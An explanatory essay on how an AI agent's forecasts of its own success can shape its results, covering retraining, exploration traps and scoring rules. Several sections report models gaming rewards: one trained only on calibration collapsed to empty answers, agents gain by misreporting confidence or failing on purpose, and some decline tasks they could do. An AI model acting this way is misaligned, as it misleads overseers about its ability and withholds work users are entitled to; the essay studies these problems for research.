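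Perdomo also shows that valid forecasts can be bad. Suppose the chance of success is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. Mixing 50% with a forecast just above it is valid, but the mixture's Brier loss is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could have here. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have a loss of only 0.01, because the result would be almost certain. An agent would succeed about half the time with the mixture, 1% of the time with a forecast of 0%, and 99% of the time with a forecast of 100%.

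The agent could not discover this from its own record. When it forecasts about 50%, it succeeds about 50% of the time, and no other forecast would have done better on those results. Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass the right calibration checks are always performatively stable in this sense. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

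### Does retraining reveal underlying ability?

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more optimistic account of strong influence. It divides the expected result into a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. If a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. For the agent, the stable signal would be something like its underlying ability.

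The straight-line response function already has this form: the signal is (1 − α)p*, and the forecast adds αp. To control strong influence, Hardt adds a penalty to the loss that discourages large predictions. A penalty of size δ makes each retraining replace p with f(p)/(1 + δ), which converges whenever α is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore tame any influence, but at a cost to calibration. Consider two tasks with signals of 40% and 10%, both with α at 0.5:

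| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast and success rate, no penalty | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Final forecast and success rate, δ = 1 | 27% and 53% | 7% and 13% |

With the penalty, the forecasts are half the success rates, but the first task's forecast is still four times the second's, so the ranking is unchanged. Hardt concludes more generally that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. For agents, that would mean good discrimination but poor calibration.

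Even the ranking is preserved only if the forecast influences every task equally. Suppose one task has a signal of 30% and an α of 0.5, while another has a signal of 40% and an α of 0.2. Without a penalty, the forecasts settle at 60% and 50%, so the task with the weaker signal ranks first. With δ at 1, they settle at 20% and 22%, and the order reverses. Hardt allows for influence that varies by task and notes that the stable predictions then need not follow the signal. An agent's forecast probably affects some tasks more than others, because extra effort helps fix only some bugs.

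"Ability" is also an inexact name for the signal. In the straight-line model, the signal equals the agent's success rate when it forecasts 0%. An agent that expects certain failure may hardly try, so this rate is a poor measure of what it can do.

With Hardt's model, developers could calculate the accurate forecast, p*, without further retraining. In the earlier example, the forecast fell from 90% to 65% and then to 52.5%. The second change was half the first, so α must be 0.5 and p* must be 40%. This works only if developers measure success precisely and nothing else about the agent changes between rounds.

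### How well the theory fits an agent

For an AI agent, "retraining" could mean a change to its weights, its memory or the text in its context. All three can change its forecasts, but they can also change its work in ways the theory doesn't include.

Training the weights is the most literal form of correction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* described an agent whose confidence fell sharply with training while its success rate hardly changed. If α is close to zero for that agent, one good round of correction should be enough. But training on a record of results can also teach an agent to do the tasks better, or to give up sooner. The response function then changes from round to round, so each forecast is fitted to a function that no longer holds.

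Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output suggests that habits learned from such training could last a long time. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% from a fixed outside source, the model's difference from that source shrinks by 10% per round, so reducing it to a tenth takes 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the data from earlier rounds, the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds. An agent that had learned to put in little effort after a low forecast might keep doing so unless developers added plenty of other transcripts or removed the old ones.

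Memory, such as the record of past results that Zhang and colleagues gave their models, fits the theory better because the weights stay fixed. A record of many past results works much like Farina and Perdomo's averaging, so it should steady forecasts that would otherwise swing back and forth, though a record of only the latest result would not. But a record of failures may also affect the agent's work directly, as earlier errors in a conversation do.

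Within a single conversation, agents seem to correct their forecasts only partly, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did with Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts. Partial correction slows convergence. If an agent with an α of 0.5 moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards its latest success rate each round, its error shrinks by 10% per round instead of the 50% it would with full correction. Small steps can also stop a forecast from overshooting, but they cannot make it settle at a point like the 60% in the bank-run function.

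The basic theory also assumes that the same forecast always has the same effect, regardless of what happened before. This assumption fails for an agent with a long history in its context. Farina and Perdomo extend their averaging result to data that depend on the whole history, though the guarantee is weaker. They show that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually appeared, but the forecasts may never settle.

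We don't know whether α ever gets close to 1 for a real agent, but Kumaran and colleagues' results give a rough estimate for GPT-4o. Near its 77% confidence threshold for answering a question, the model was about 12 points more likely to answer when its confidence was ten points higher. If it gets 77% of those additional answers right, and declining counts as failure, its success rate rises by about 9 points, so α is roughly 0.9. This estimate assumes that confidence caused the whole change in answering, and it applies only near the threshold, in an old model that did no further work on the questions. It suggests that decisions about whether to attempt a task could bring an agent close to the point where forecasts and results take a long time to agree, or where their agreement depends on the starting forecast.

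Those same decisions undermine the theory's most basic assumption, that every forecast produces a result to learn from, because a declined task produces none.

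## Why can a forecast that is too low go uncorrected?

A forecast that is too low may stop an agent from attempting a task, and without an attempt the agent gets no evidence that the forecast was wrong. A forecast that is too high leads to an attempt, and any failures then lower the forecast. An agent that learns from its own record therefore tends to correct its overestimates but keep some of its underestimates. Current agents mostly overestimate their chances, which gives them some protection from this problem.

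### One failure can be enough

Suppose an agent's true success rate on some kind of task is 70%. The agent estimates this rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), a standard rule that gives one half before the first attempt. It attempts a task whenever the estimate is at least one half, which makes sense if a success gains as much as a failure loses.

The estimate is at least one half exactly when the agent has at least as many successes as failures. The agent therefore keeps trying until its failures outnumber its successes. It then stops for good, because its estimate never changes without new attempts.

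Let q be the probability that this ever happens. The first attempt fails with probability 0.3, and the agent stops at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds and is one success ahead. To stop from there, it must first lose that lead and then fall one behind. Each of these steps is a net loss of one, just like the original problem, so each has probability q and both together have probability q². This gives

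q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

The equation's solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7 (about 43%), and the smaller one is correct. The chance of having stopped starts at zero and grows as the agent makes more attempts, but this chance can't exceed 0.3/0.7, because putting any value up to 0.3/0.7 into the right-hand side gives a result no higher than 0.3/0.7.

Of those 43 percentage points, 30 come from agents that fail their first attempt and never make a second. Agents that stop are left with forecasts between 33% and 50%, while the forecasts of the others approach 70%. The average forecast across all agents ends up at about 55%, 15 points too low, even though every agent counted its own results correctly.

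If the true rate were 30%, the equation would be q = 0.7 + 0.3q², whose only solution from 0 to 1 is q = 1. The agent would always stop, after 2.5 attempts on average, so its initial overestimate would not last long.

The next table shows the trap for other success rates. The last column assumes that each task has a dollar to win or lose.

| True success rate | Chance of stopping for good | Average long-run profit lost per task offered |
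|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 13 cents |
| 70% | 43% | 17 cents |
| 80% | 25% | 15 cents |
| 90% | 11% | 9 cents |

### The same trap in other fields

Computer scientists study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A greedy player always picks the option that looks best so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the classic failure, in which the player tries each option once, the best one happens to pay nothing while another pays, and the player never tries the best one again.

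They also prove that greedy play can get stuck forever on any problem with a "decoy", an imaginary world in which an inferior option is the best one and gives the same reward as it does in reality. For the agent, that option is declining, which gives zero reward whether its success rate is 70% or 40%, so an agent that only declines never learns which rate is true. The proof shows only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero. That chance can be very small, and the 43% figure applies only to the example.

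Researchers who study organizations call the same asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. People and organizations can therefore look risk averse without disliking risk.

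The bias can arise even if the learner never stops completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its draws has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time, because a bad start is followed by fewer draws and so keeps more weight in the average. An agent that makes one attempt at a task it rates poorly and ten at a task it rates highly would have the same bias.

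Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule solves only part of the problem. Denrell proves that learners who do this are right on average, but if they sample more after good results, most of them still end up with an estimate that is too low. The average is right because a few large overestimates offset many small underestimates.

People don't always learn to avoid risky options. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert tested people on options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk.

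Game theorists call the stuck agent's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player acts in the best way given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, because no player sees evidence against them. The stuck agent is like a single player whose only wrong belief is about the tasks it declines.

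At the fixed points in the previous section, the forecast matched a success rate that it had helped to produce, but here there is no success rate to match.

In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the same researchers show that very patient players with long lives end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which beliefs about the other players are correct. Patience matters because experimenting means accepting a loss now for a benefit later. Suppose the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. After one failure, another attempt loses 33 cents on average. But there is still a 25% chance that the true rate is above one half, and knowing the rate exactly would be worth about 8 cents on every future task. An agent with hundreds of such tasks ahead should therefore keep testing for a while, whereas an agent with only two left is right to stop.

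### Predictions that harm patients and still look good

Hospitals can have a related problem even when their predictions start out accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it.

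Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with treatment but only 20% without it. The new policy halves survival in the second group, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

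van Amsterdam and colleagues derive the conditions for this in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only patients whose predicted chance of a good outcome is above a threshold. Discrimination cannot get worse if the treatment never reduces any group's chances. The policy harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that helps them or introduces one that hurts them. Both conditions hold when a hospital stops giving a helpful treatment to patients with a poor prognosis.

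The model in the example does not stay calibrated, however, because it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, of whom only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment has no effect. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new results, the model would predict 20% and be calibrated again, which would make the harm harder to see.

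Much of this carries over to an agent that used to attempt every task and now declines those with low forecasts. Attempting a task corresponds to treatment, and it never lowers the chance of success, because a declined task cannot succeed. If developers count declined tasks as failures, the agent's AUROC will rise. For example, if the agent succeeds at 80% of one kind of task and 40% of another, and the two are equally common, declining the second kind raises its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92, although the agent has learned nothing.

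When an AI system declines a task, there is no result to compare with its forecast. A hospital, by contrast, can see whether an untreated patient lives or dies, so it could notice that survival has fallen below the prediction.

The second, more reassuring difference is that an agent has no chance of success unless it attempts the task. The hospital went wrong because it predicted survival when it needed to know how much the treatment would help. For an agent, the chance of success if it tries is the same as how much trying helps. An agent with accurate forecasts and a sensible threshold therefore declines the right tasks, and it falls into the trap only if a forecast is too low to begin with.

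A forecast can also become too low over time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital will not notice that some of these patients could now benefit. Similarly, an agent that keeps its old record after an upgrade may keep declining tasks it could now do.

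### Does the trap matter for overconfident agents?

Overconfident agents, such as those that accepted too many of Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, attempt the tasks and so can learn from them. But Claude Opus 5's low ratings of its own work and GPT-4o's caution about answering questions show that not every agent is overconfident. An agent that is overconfident on average may also underestimate itself on some kinds of task. Still, the trap is probably uncommon in agents that start each task with no record of earlier ones.

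Low forecasts could go uncorrected more often when agents remember their failures. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested agents that store lessons from their own runs. A mistaken lesson can shape the next run, and the agent then draws the same lesson from that run. On simulated household tasks, one method of storing lessons reduced Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29% to 7%. But the same method raised the success rates of two other models, from 70% to 88% and from 73% to 97%, so storing lessons is not always harmful. The mistaken lessons also may not have been pessimistic.

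*Sentry* (2026) gives an example closer to excessive caution. A shopping agent had rules in its context for recovering from past failures. After finding a matching product, it kept comparing alternatives and took no action.

Small models can have the opposite problem of repeating a failed action instead of giving up after one failure. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of a small agent's failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run, and telling it not to repeat itself did not help.

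Training that penalizes failure could build a self-sustaining low forecast into a model's weights. If training penalizes a wrong answer more than declining, a model may learn to decline a whole class of tasks. Later training then has no successes in that class to reward. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes the term "learned incapacity" for models that say they cannot do something they can do, because training penalized them for it. The paper offers the term as a metaphor and concerns topics that developers consider risky, so it is weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

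Automatic monitors that abort runs they predict will fail could also keep forecasts too low, even if the agent doesn't change. If developers record every aborted run as a failure and retrain the monitor on those records, each mistaken abort becomes evidence for more aborts. For a similar problem in medicine, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This is a partial remedy because it prevents false evidence from accumulating but does not show how the aborted runs would have turned out.

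### Do language models explore?

An agent whose forecast is too low could correct it by occasionally trying an option that looks bad. Language models do this less than they should. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model usually settled on one helper within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Staying with the worse helper meant only about five fewer correct answers out of 50, but the models would probably miss larger differences too if they never tried the other helper.

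A model may also reject an option because of its name. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models three options with fixed rewards. Qwen3-32B's losses from bad choices were 16% of the maximum possible when the options had meaningless names, and 79% when the best option was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much harder to mislead, except when it was choosing which clothes to recommend. A task description that sounds difficult might similarly lead an agent to reject the task before it has any track record.

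Asking models to explore has mixed results. Austin and colleagues found that warning models about misleading names and telling them to explore usually helped when the names were misleading and did harm when they were accurate. In Choi and colleagues' larger tests, models told to balance exploring with using what they knew often did worse than choosing a helper at random. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was associated with no more exploration on two of three measures and only slightly more on the third.

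Making a model's output more random doesn't solve the problem either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that this mainly changes how the behavior looks and leaves the underlying strategy rigid.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) provides some evidence from longer tasks. It reviews 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and in 38 of them the agent had settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. However, the agent was choosing between strategies, not deciding whether to attempt a task.

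### Optimism and forced attempts

One remedy is to deliberately start with an estimate that is too high. Suppose the agent with a true success rate of 70% begins as if it had already seen four successes and one failure, for an initial estimate of 80%. It now stops only when its failures exceed its successes by four. The chance of this is (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 3% instead of 43%. The drawback is that the agent loses more on tasks it should decline. If its true success rate is 30%, it makes 10 attempts and loses $4 on average before stopping, instead of making 2.5 attempts and losing $1. Overconfidence has the same benefit and drawback when it is unintended.

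Another remedy is to force the agent to attempt, say, one in 20 of the tasks it would otherwise decline. If the agent with a true success rate of 70% stops, it needs an average of 2.5 forced attempts to bring its estimate back to one half, which takes about 50 tasks. But where the true rate is 30%, the forced attempts eventually cost about 2 cents per task offered, for as long as the rule applies.

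A third method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the estimate that is larger for options with few attempts and grows slowly over time. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou use a version of it to choose how an agent draws on its memory. The bonus is c√(log N/n), where n is the number of attempts, N would here be the number of tasks offered so far, and c sets how much the agent explores. With c at 0.2, an agent that fails every time would attempt the 1st, 3rd, 23rd and 855th tasks. It would never stop trying completely, but its attempts at tasks it cannot do would become rarer.

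Learning more slowly also helps, as Denrell and March point out, because one bad result then changes the estimate less. But a slower learner takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

All these remedies place the burden on the current user and give later users most of the benefit, as Slivkins and colleagues note for exploration in general. Someone who needs a database repaired today has little reason to accept an attempt that the agent expects to fail. Developers can avoid this by running declined tasks on a copy of the database and checking the results with tests. That takes only computing time, but it works only for tasks that they can copy, not for negotiating with a customer, for instance.

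## Does rewarding accurate forecasts make an agent report its chances honestly?

Rewarding accurate forecasts makes an agent report its chances honestly only if the forecasts do not affect its results. If they do, the agent can usually score better by misreporting, because a different forecast can make the result easier to predict. Adding a reward for success removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it also encourages the agent to exaggerate its chances if confidence helps it succeed. Training with such rewards has made small models much better calibrated, but the forecasts in those experiments had little or no chance to affect the results, so this problem remains untested.

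### Why honesty pays when forecasts change nothing

Suppose an agent will fix a bug 60% of the time whatever it forecasts. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while forecasts of 50% and 70% both have an expected loss of 0.25. Misreporting by ten percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected loss.

Every strictly proper scoring rule works like this, and a graph shows why. If we plot an honest agent's expected score against its chance of success, the Brier score gives a bowl-shaped curve, highest at 0% and 100%, where results are easy to predict, and lowest at 50%. An agent that misreports gets an expected score on the straight line that touches the curve at its false report. That line lies below the curve everywhere else, so only an honest report reaches the curve. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which says that the curve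 bends upwards in this way for every strictly proper rule.

### What an agent gains by misreporting

Once the forecast can move the chance of success, the agent gains by moving that chance towards 0% or 100%, as with the biased coin earlier. Suppose that p* is 60% and α is 0.3, and the agent forecasts 61% instead of 60%. Its chance of success rises to 60.3%, so its forecast is 0.7 percentage points too high, which adds about 0.00005 to its penalty. But the result is also slightly easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by about 0.0006, or 12 times as much. The reduction is larger for small misreports because it is proportional to the misreport, while the increase is proportional to the misreport's square.

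Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. For any such rule, there are response functions with a single fixed point and a slope below 1 for which some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. It would take a coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 50% under the Brier score. Chan had already shown in a simpler model that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and had constructed a class of rules that avoids it there.

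With the straight-line response function and α below 0.5, the report with the lowest expected Brier loss is

p = p* + α(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2α)

If this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best report is the nearer end. The table shows two examples, and then the second again with a reward of 1 for success:

| p* | α | What the agent is rewarded for | Best report | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
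| 60% | 0.3 | Accuracy | 67.5% | 62.25% |
| 40% | 0.45 | Accuracy | 0% | 22% |
| 40% | 0.45 | Accuracy and success | 100% | 67% |

In the first case, the agent exaggerates by about five points to lower its expected loss from 0.240 to 0.238. An agent that maximizes its score will exaggerate even for a gain this small.

In the second case, the formula gives −5%, so the best report is 0%. The agent's expected loss is then 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 40%. But the agent succeeds only 22% of the time instead of 40%. Rewarding accuracy alone has nearly halved the success rate, although the agent never chose to do worse work.

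Rewarding success as well as accuracy reverses the direction of the misreport. The expected reward is now the chance of success minus the expected Brier loss. This reward is 0 for a report of 0%, 0.16 for 40% and 0.34 for 100%, so the agent reports 100% even though it fails a third of the time.

With this combined reward, the best report is too high by α times the report, unless it reaches 100%. Even when the influence is weak, with α at 0.1, a p* of 40% gives a best report of 45% and an actual chance of 40.5%. If only accuracy were rewarded, the best report would be only about one point too low. If α is negative, so that confidence makes the agent careless, the combined reward favors forecasts that are too low.

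### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the strength of influence, α, limits the error. When an agent forecasts success or failure under the Brier score, its best report differs from the actual chance by at most α/2. The error can therefore be up to 5 percentage points when α is 0.1, and up to 22.5 points when α is 0.45, which is close to the 22 points in the second case. Adding the reward for success doubles the limit to α.

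The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has a lower limit of about 0.22α. In simulations of 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common under the Brier score.

In simulations with two outcomes, the Brier limit was exact for α up to 0.5, but above that the errors became smaller. Small errors can still accompany large harm. When α is close to 1, almost any forecast nearly fulfills itself, so the agent can report an extreme forecast and still be almost right. For example, if p* is 40% and α is 0.9, the best report is 0%, and the agent then succeeds 4% of the time. A calibration test would show an error of only four points, even though an honest forecast would have produced a success rate ten times as high.

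### Can a better scoring rule help?

When there are two possible outcomes, developers who know an upper limit on α can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. The error equals α times the ratio of the score curve's steepness to its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, for which this ratio is the same everywhere and can be made very small.

The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. To keep the error within one point when α is 0.5, the exponential rule has to penalize a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. A model trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about how to forecast tasks with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

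With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is still at least proportional to the strength of that influence. Developers therefore have a reason to ask an agent a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will pass a given test, rather than whether it will succeed, partly succeed or fail.

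They could also ask for a separate forecast for each approach the agent might take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this can make accurate forecasts possible where none existed. The earlier agent with the 70% threshold had no accurate single forecast, but it could truthfully say that it would succeed 80% of the time with tests and 50% without them.

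Scoring a separate forecast for each approach can still reward dishonesty if the forecasts decide which approach the agent takes. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm also applies to a bug with two possible fixes. A rewrite works 50% of the time and a quick patch 25%, and the developer chooses the fix with the higher forecast. If the agent reports both chances honestly, the developer chooses the rewrite and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the agent reports 25% for the patch but only 20% for the rewrite, the developer chooses the patch and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody tries the rewrite, so the false forecast goes unnoticed.

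Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such manipulation in general. In this example, however, adding a reward for success does prevent it. If the agent receives 1 for success minus its Brier loss, it earns 0.25 on average by being honest and about 0.06 by telling the lie. For the general case, Boeken and colleagues reward the developer's goal and add an accuracy reward small enough that it can never outweigh the difference in goal reward between two approaches.

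This solution assumes that the forecast affects the result only through the choice of approach. If a forecast of 25% also makes the agent work less carefully on the patch, the solution does not remove that effect. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

### Failing on purpose

An agent that does the work itself can get a perfect accuracy score more simply, by forecasting 0% and then failing. In the earlier cases the forecast itself changed the result, but here the agent changes it through its actions, so this can happen even when α is zero.

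Suppose the agent can choose any success rate q up to its true ability, and its forecast has no influence of its own. Its best forecast is then q, with an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q). Failing every time brings the loss down to zero, while an honest attempt at a task with a 60% chance of success has a loss of 0.24. If developers also pay 1 for success, the best attainable reward is

q − q(1 − q) = q²

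This rises with the success rate, so failing on purpose no longer pays. The table compares this reward with two others, assuming an honest forecast each time:

| Success rate | Accuracy only (Brier) | Success minus Brier loss | Success minus logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
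| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for a model that gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right.

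If the Brier loss has a weight of 1, the reward for success must be at least 1 to ensure that the agent never gains by failing on purpose. With a reward of 0.5, an agent with less than a 50% chance of success would still do better by failing on purpose. No fixed reward is enough for the logarithmic loss, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With a reward of 1, for example, the agent does better by trying only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

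The theorem also assumes that each answer's probability of being correct doesn't depend on the confidence the model states (α = 0). The third case above shows what can happen when it does. In addition, the theorem describes the optimal behavior under the reward, which training may not find.

Damani and colleagues observed the predicted failure when they rewarded a model only for accurate forecasts. The model initially answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. After they trained its whole output using only the Brier loss, its answer accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated. The model didn't have to intend to fail, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward.

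Applying the calibration reward only to the part of the output that discussed and stated confidence prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed at 62%. This works because the calibration reward no longer trains the model's answers.

The logarithmic loss caused a similar collapse in a small test, even with a reward for success. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier loss, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic loss did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, so an incentive to fail does not always make a model fail.

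Even with the success reward, an agent that forecasts before it works has less reason to try after a low forecast. Once it has stated a forecast p, succeeding earns it 2p more than failing. Extra work that raises its chance of success by ten points is therefore worth 0.18 after a forecast of 90%, but only 0.02 after a forecast of 10%. With a reward for success alone, the same work would be worth 0.10 in both cases.

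If training also penalizes long runs, an agent that has made a low forecast may get more reward by giving up. The agent could then learn to fulfill its own forecasts, even if they had no influence before training. A larger success reward would reduce this effect. With a reward of 2, the extra work would be worth 0.28 after the high forecast and 0.12 after the low one. No experiment appears to have tested whether agents learn to fulfill their forecasts in this way.

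### What calibration training has achieved

Most calibration training scores a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer a question, discuss what might be wrong with its answer and then state its confidence. They compared this with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers:

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
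|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was 90% to 100% for almost every answer, and its calibration on other tests got worse. On those other tests, the combined reward halved the calibration error compared with no training, but the remaining average error of 21 points is still large.

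Prompting the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and Brier loss in the same way, and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model answered before stating its confidence, so the stated number could not change whether the answer was right. The experiment's design therefore satisfied the theorem's main assumption. That assumption may not hold when an agent forecasts at the start of a task or repeatedly during it, because the forecast could affect whether the agent succeeds.

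*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, comes closer to that situation. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. At each step, the agent chose an action and then stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and training rewarded both success and confidence that matched the result.

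Four versions of this reward lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. A control that rewarded success and the correct output format left the calibration error at 0.43, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts took more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the agent's average confidence before training was 47.5%. Always forecasting 5.7% would have almost no calibration error and a Brier loss of about 0.054. The trained agents' losses ranged from 0.044, only slightly better than this constant forecast, to 0.054, which is no better.

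The agent did learn something about individual tasks, as its AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But its ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task did not clearly change. Over the first three steps, that AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. This comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks with both successes and failures, too few to detect a small improvement. Hathidara also trained each version only once, so differences between the four rewards may be due to chance.

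Each of the four rewards added a term to the Brier loss to stop the agent from always giving the same forecast or extreme forecasts, but this term can reward dishonesty. In one version, an agent with a true chance q earned the most by reporting (q + 0.2)/1.4. For a true chance of 5.7%, the highest-earning report was 18%, close to the trained agent's average of 16%. Its remaining overconfidence may therefore come from the reward rather than a failure to learn.

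On text adventure games, the trained agent did learn to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%. Because training also rewarded success, the increase doesn't show that better forecasts helped. On a shopping task, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time both before and after training, which is too rarely to draw conclusions.

Hathidara did not test whether stated confidence affected the results. The agent stated its confidence after choosing each action. According to the paper, the information available at the next step was the prompt, earlier actions and feedback. If this did not include the earlier confidence figures, those figures could not have directly affected the agent's work. The steady success rate on ALFWorld would then be little evidence of how an agent performs when it can read its own forecasts.

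### Taking the influence out of the score

Developers can also avoid rewarding manipulation by holding the chance of success fixed while they adjust the forecast. When training changes a forecast slightly, the expected Brier score changes for two reasons, which add up to

2(f(p) − p) + α(2p − 1)

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual chance of success. The second is the gain from making the result easier to predict. In the case with p* at 40% and α at 0.45, the first term is zero at the honest forecast and the second is −0.09, so training pushes the forecast down towards 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues describe objectives that drop the second term. One uses a "stop-gradient", which makes the training software treat the outcome probabilities as constants. The forecast then stays at 40%. Repeated retraining on recorded results has the same effect, and the forecast settles under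 the conditions described earlier.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on live attempts keeps the second term. If attempts that begin with a lower forecast earn more reward, training reinforces lower forecasts, even when the forecast itself caused the difference. Damani and colleagues applied the calibration reward only to the forecast to prevent their model's collapse. That keeps the reward from reinforcing bad work, but a forecast made before the work could still earn a better score by changing the result.

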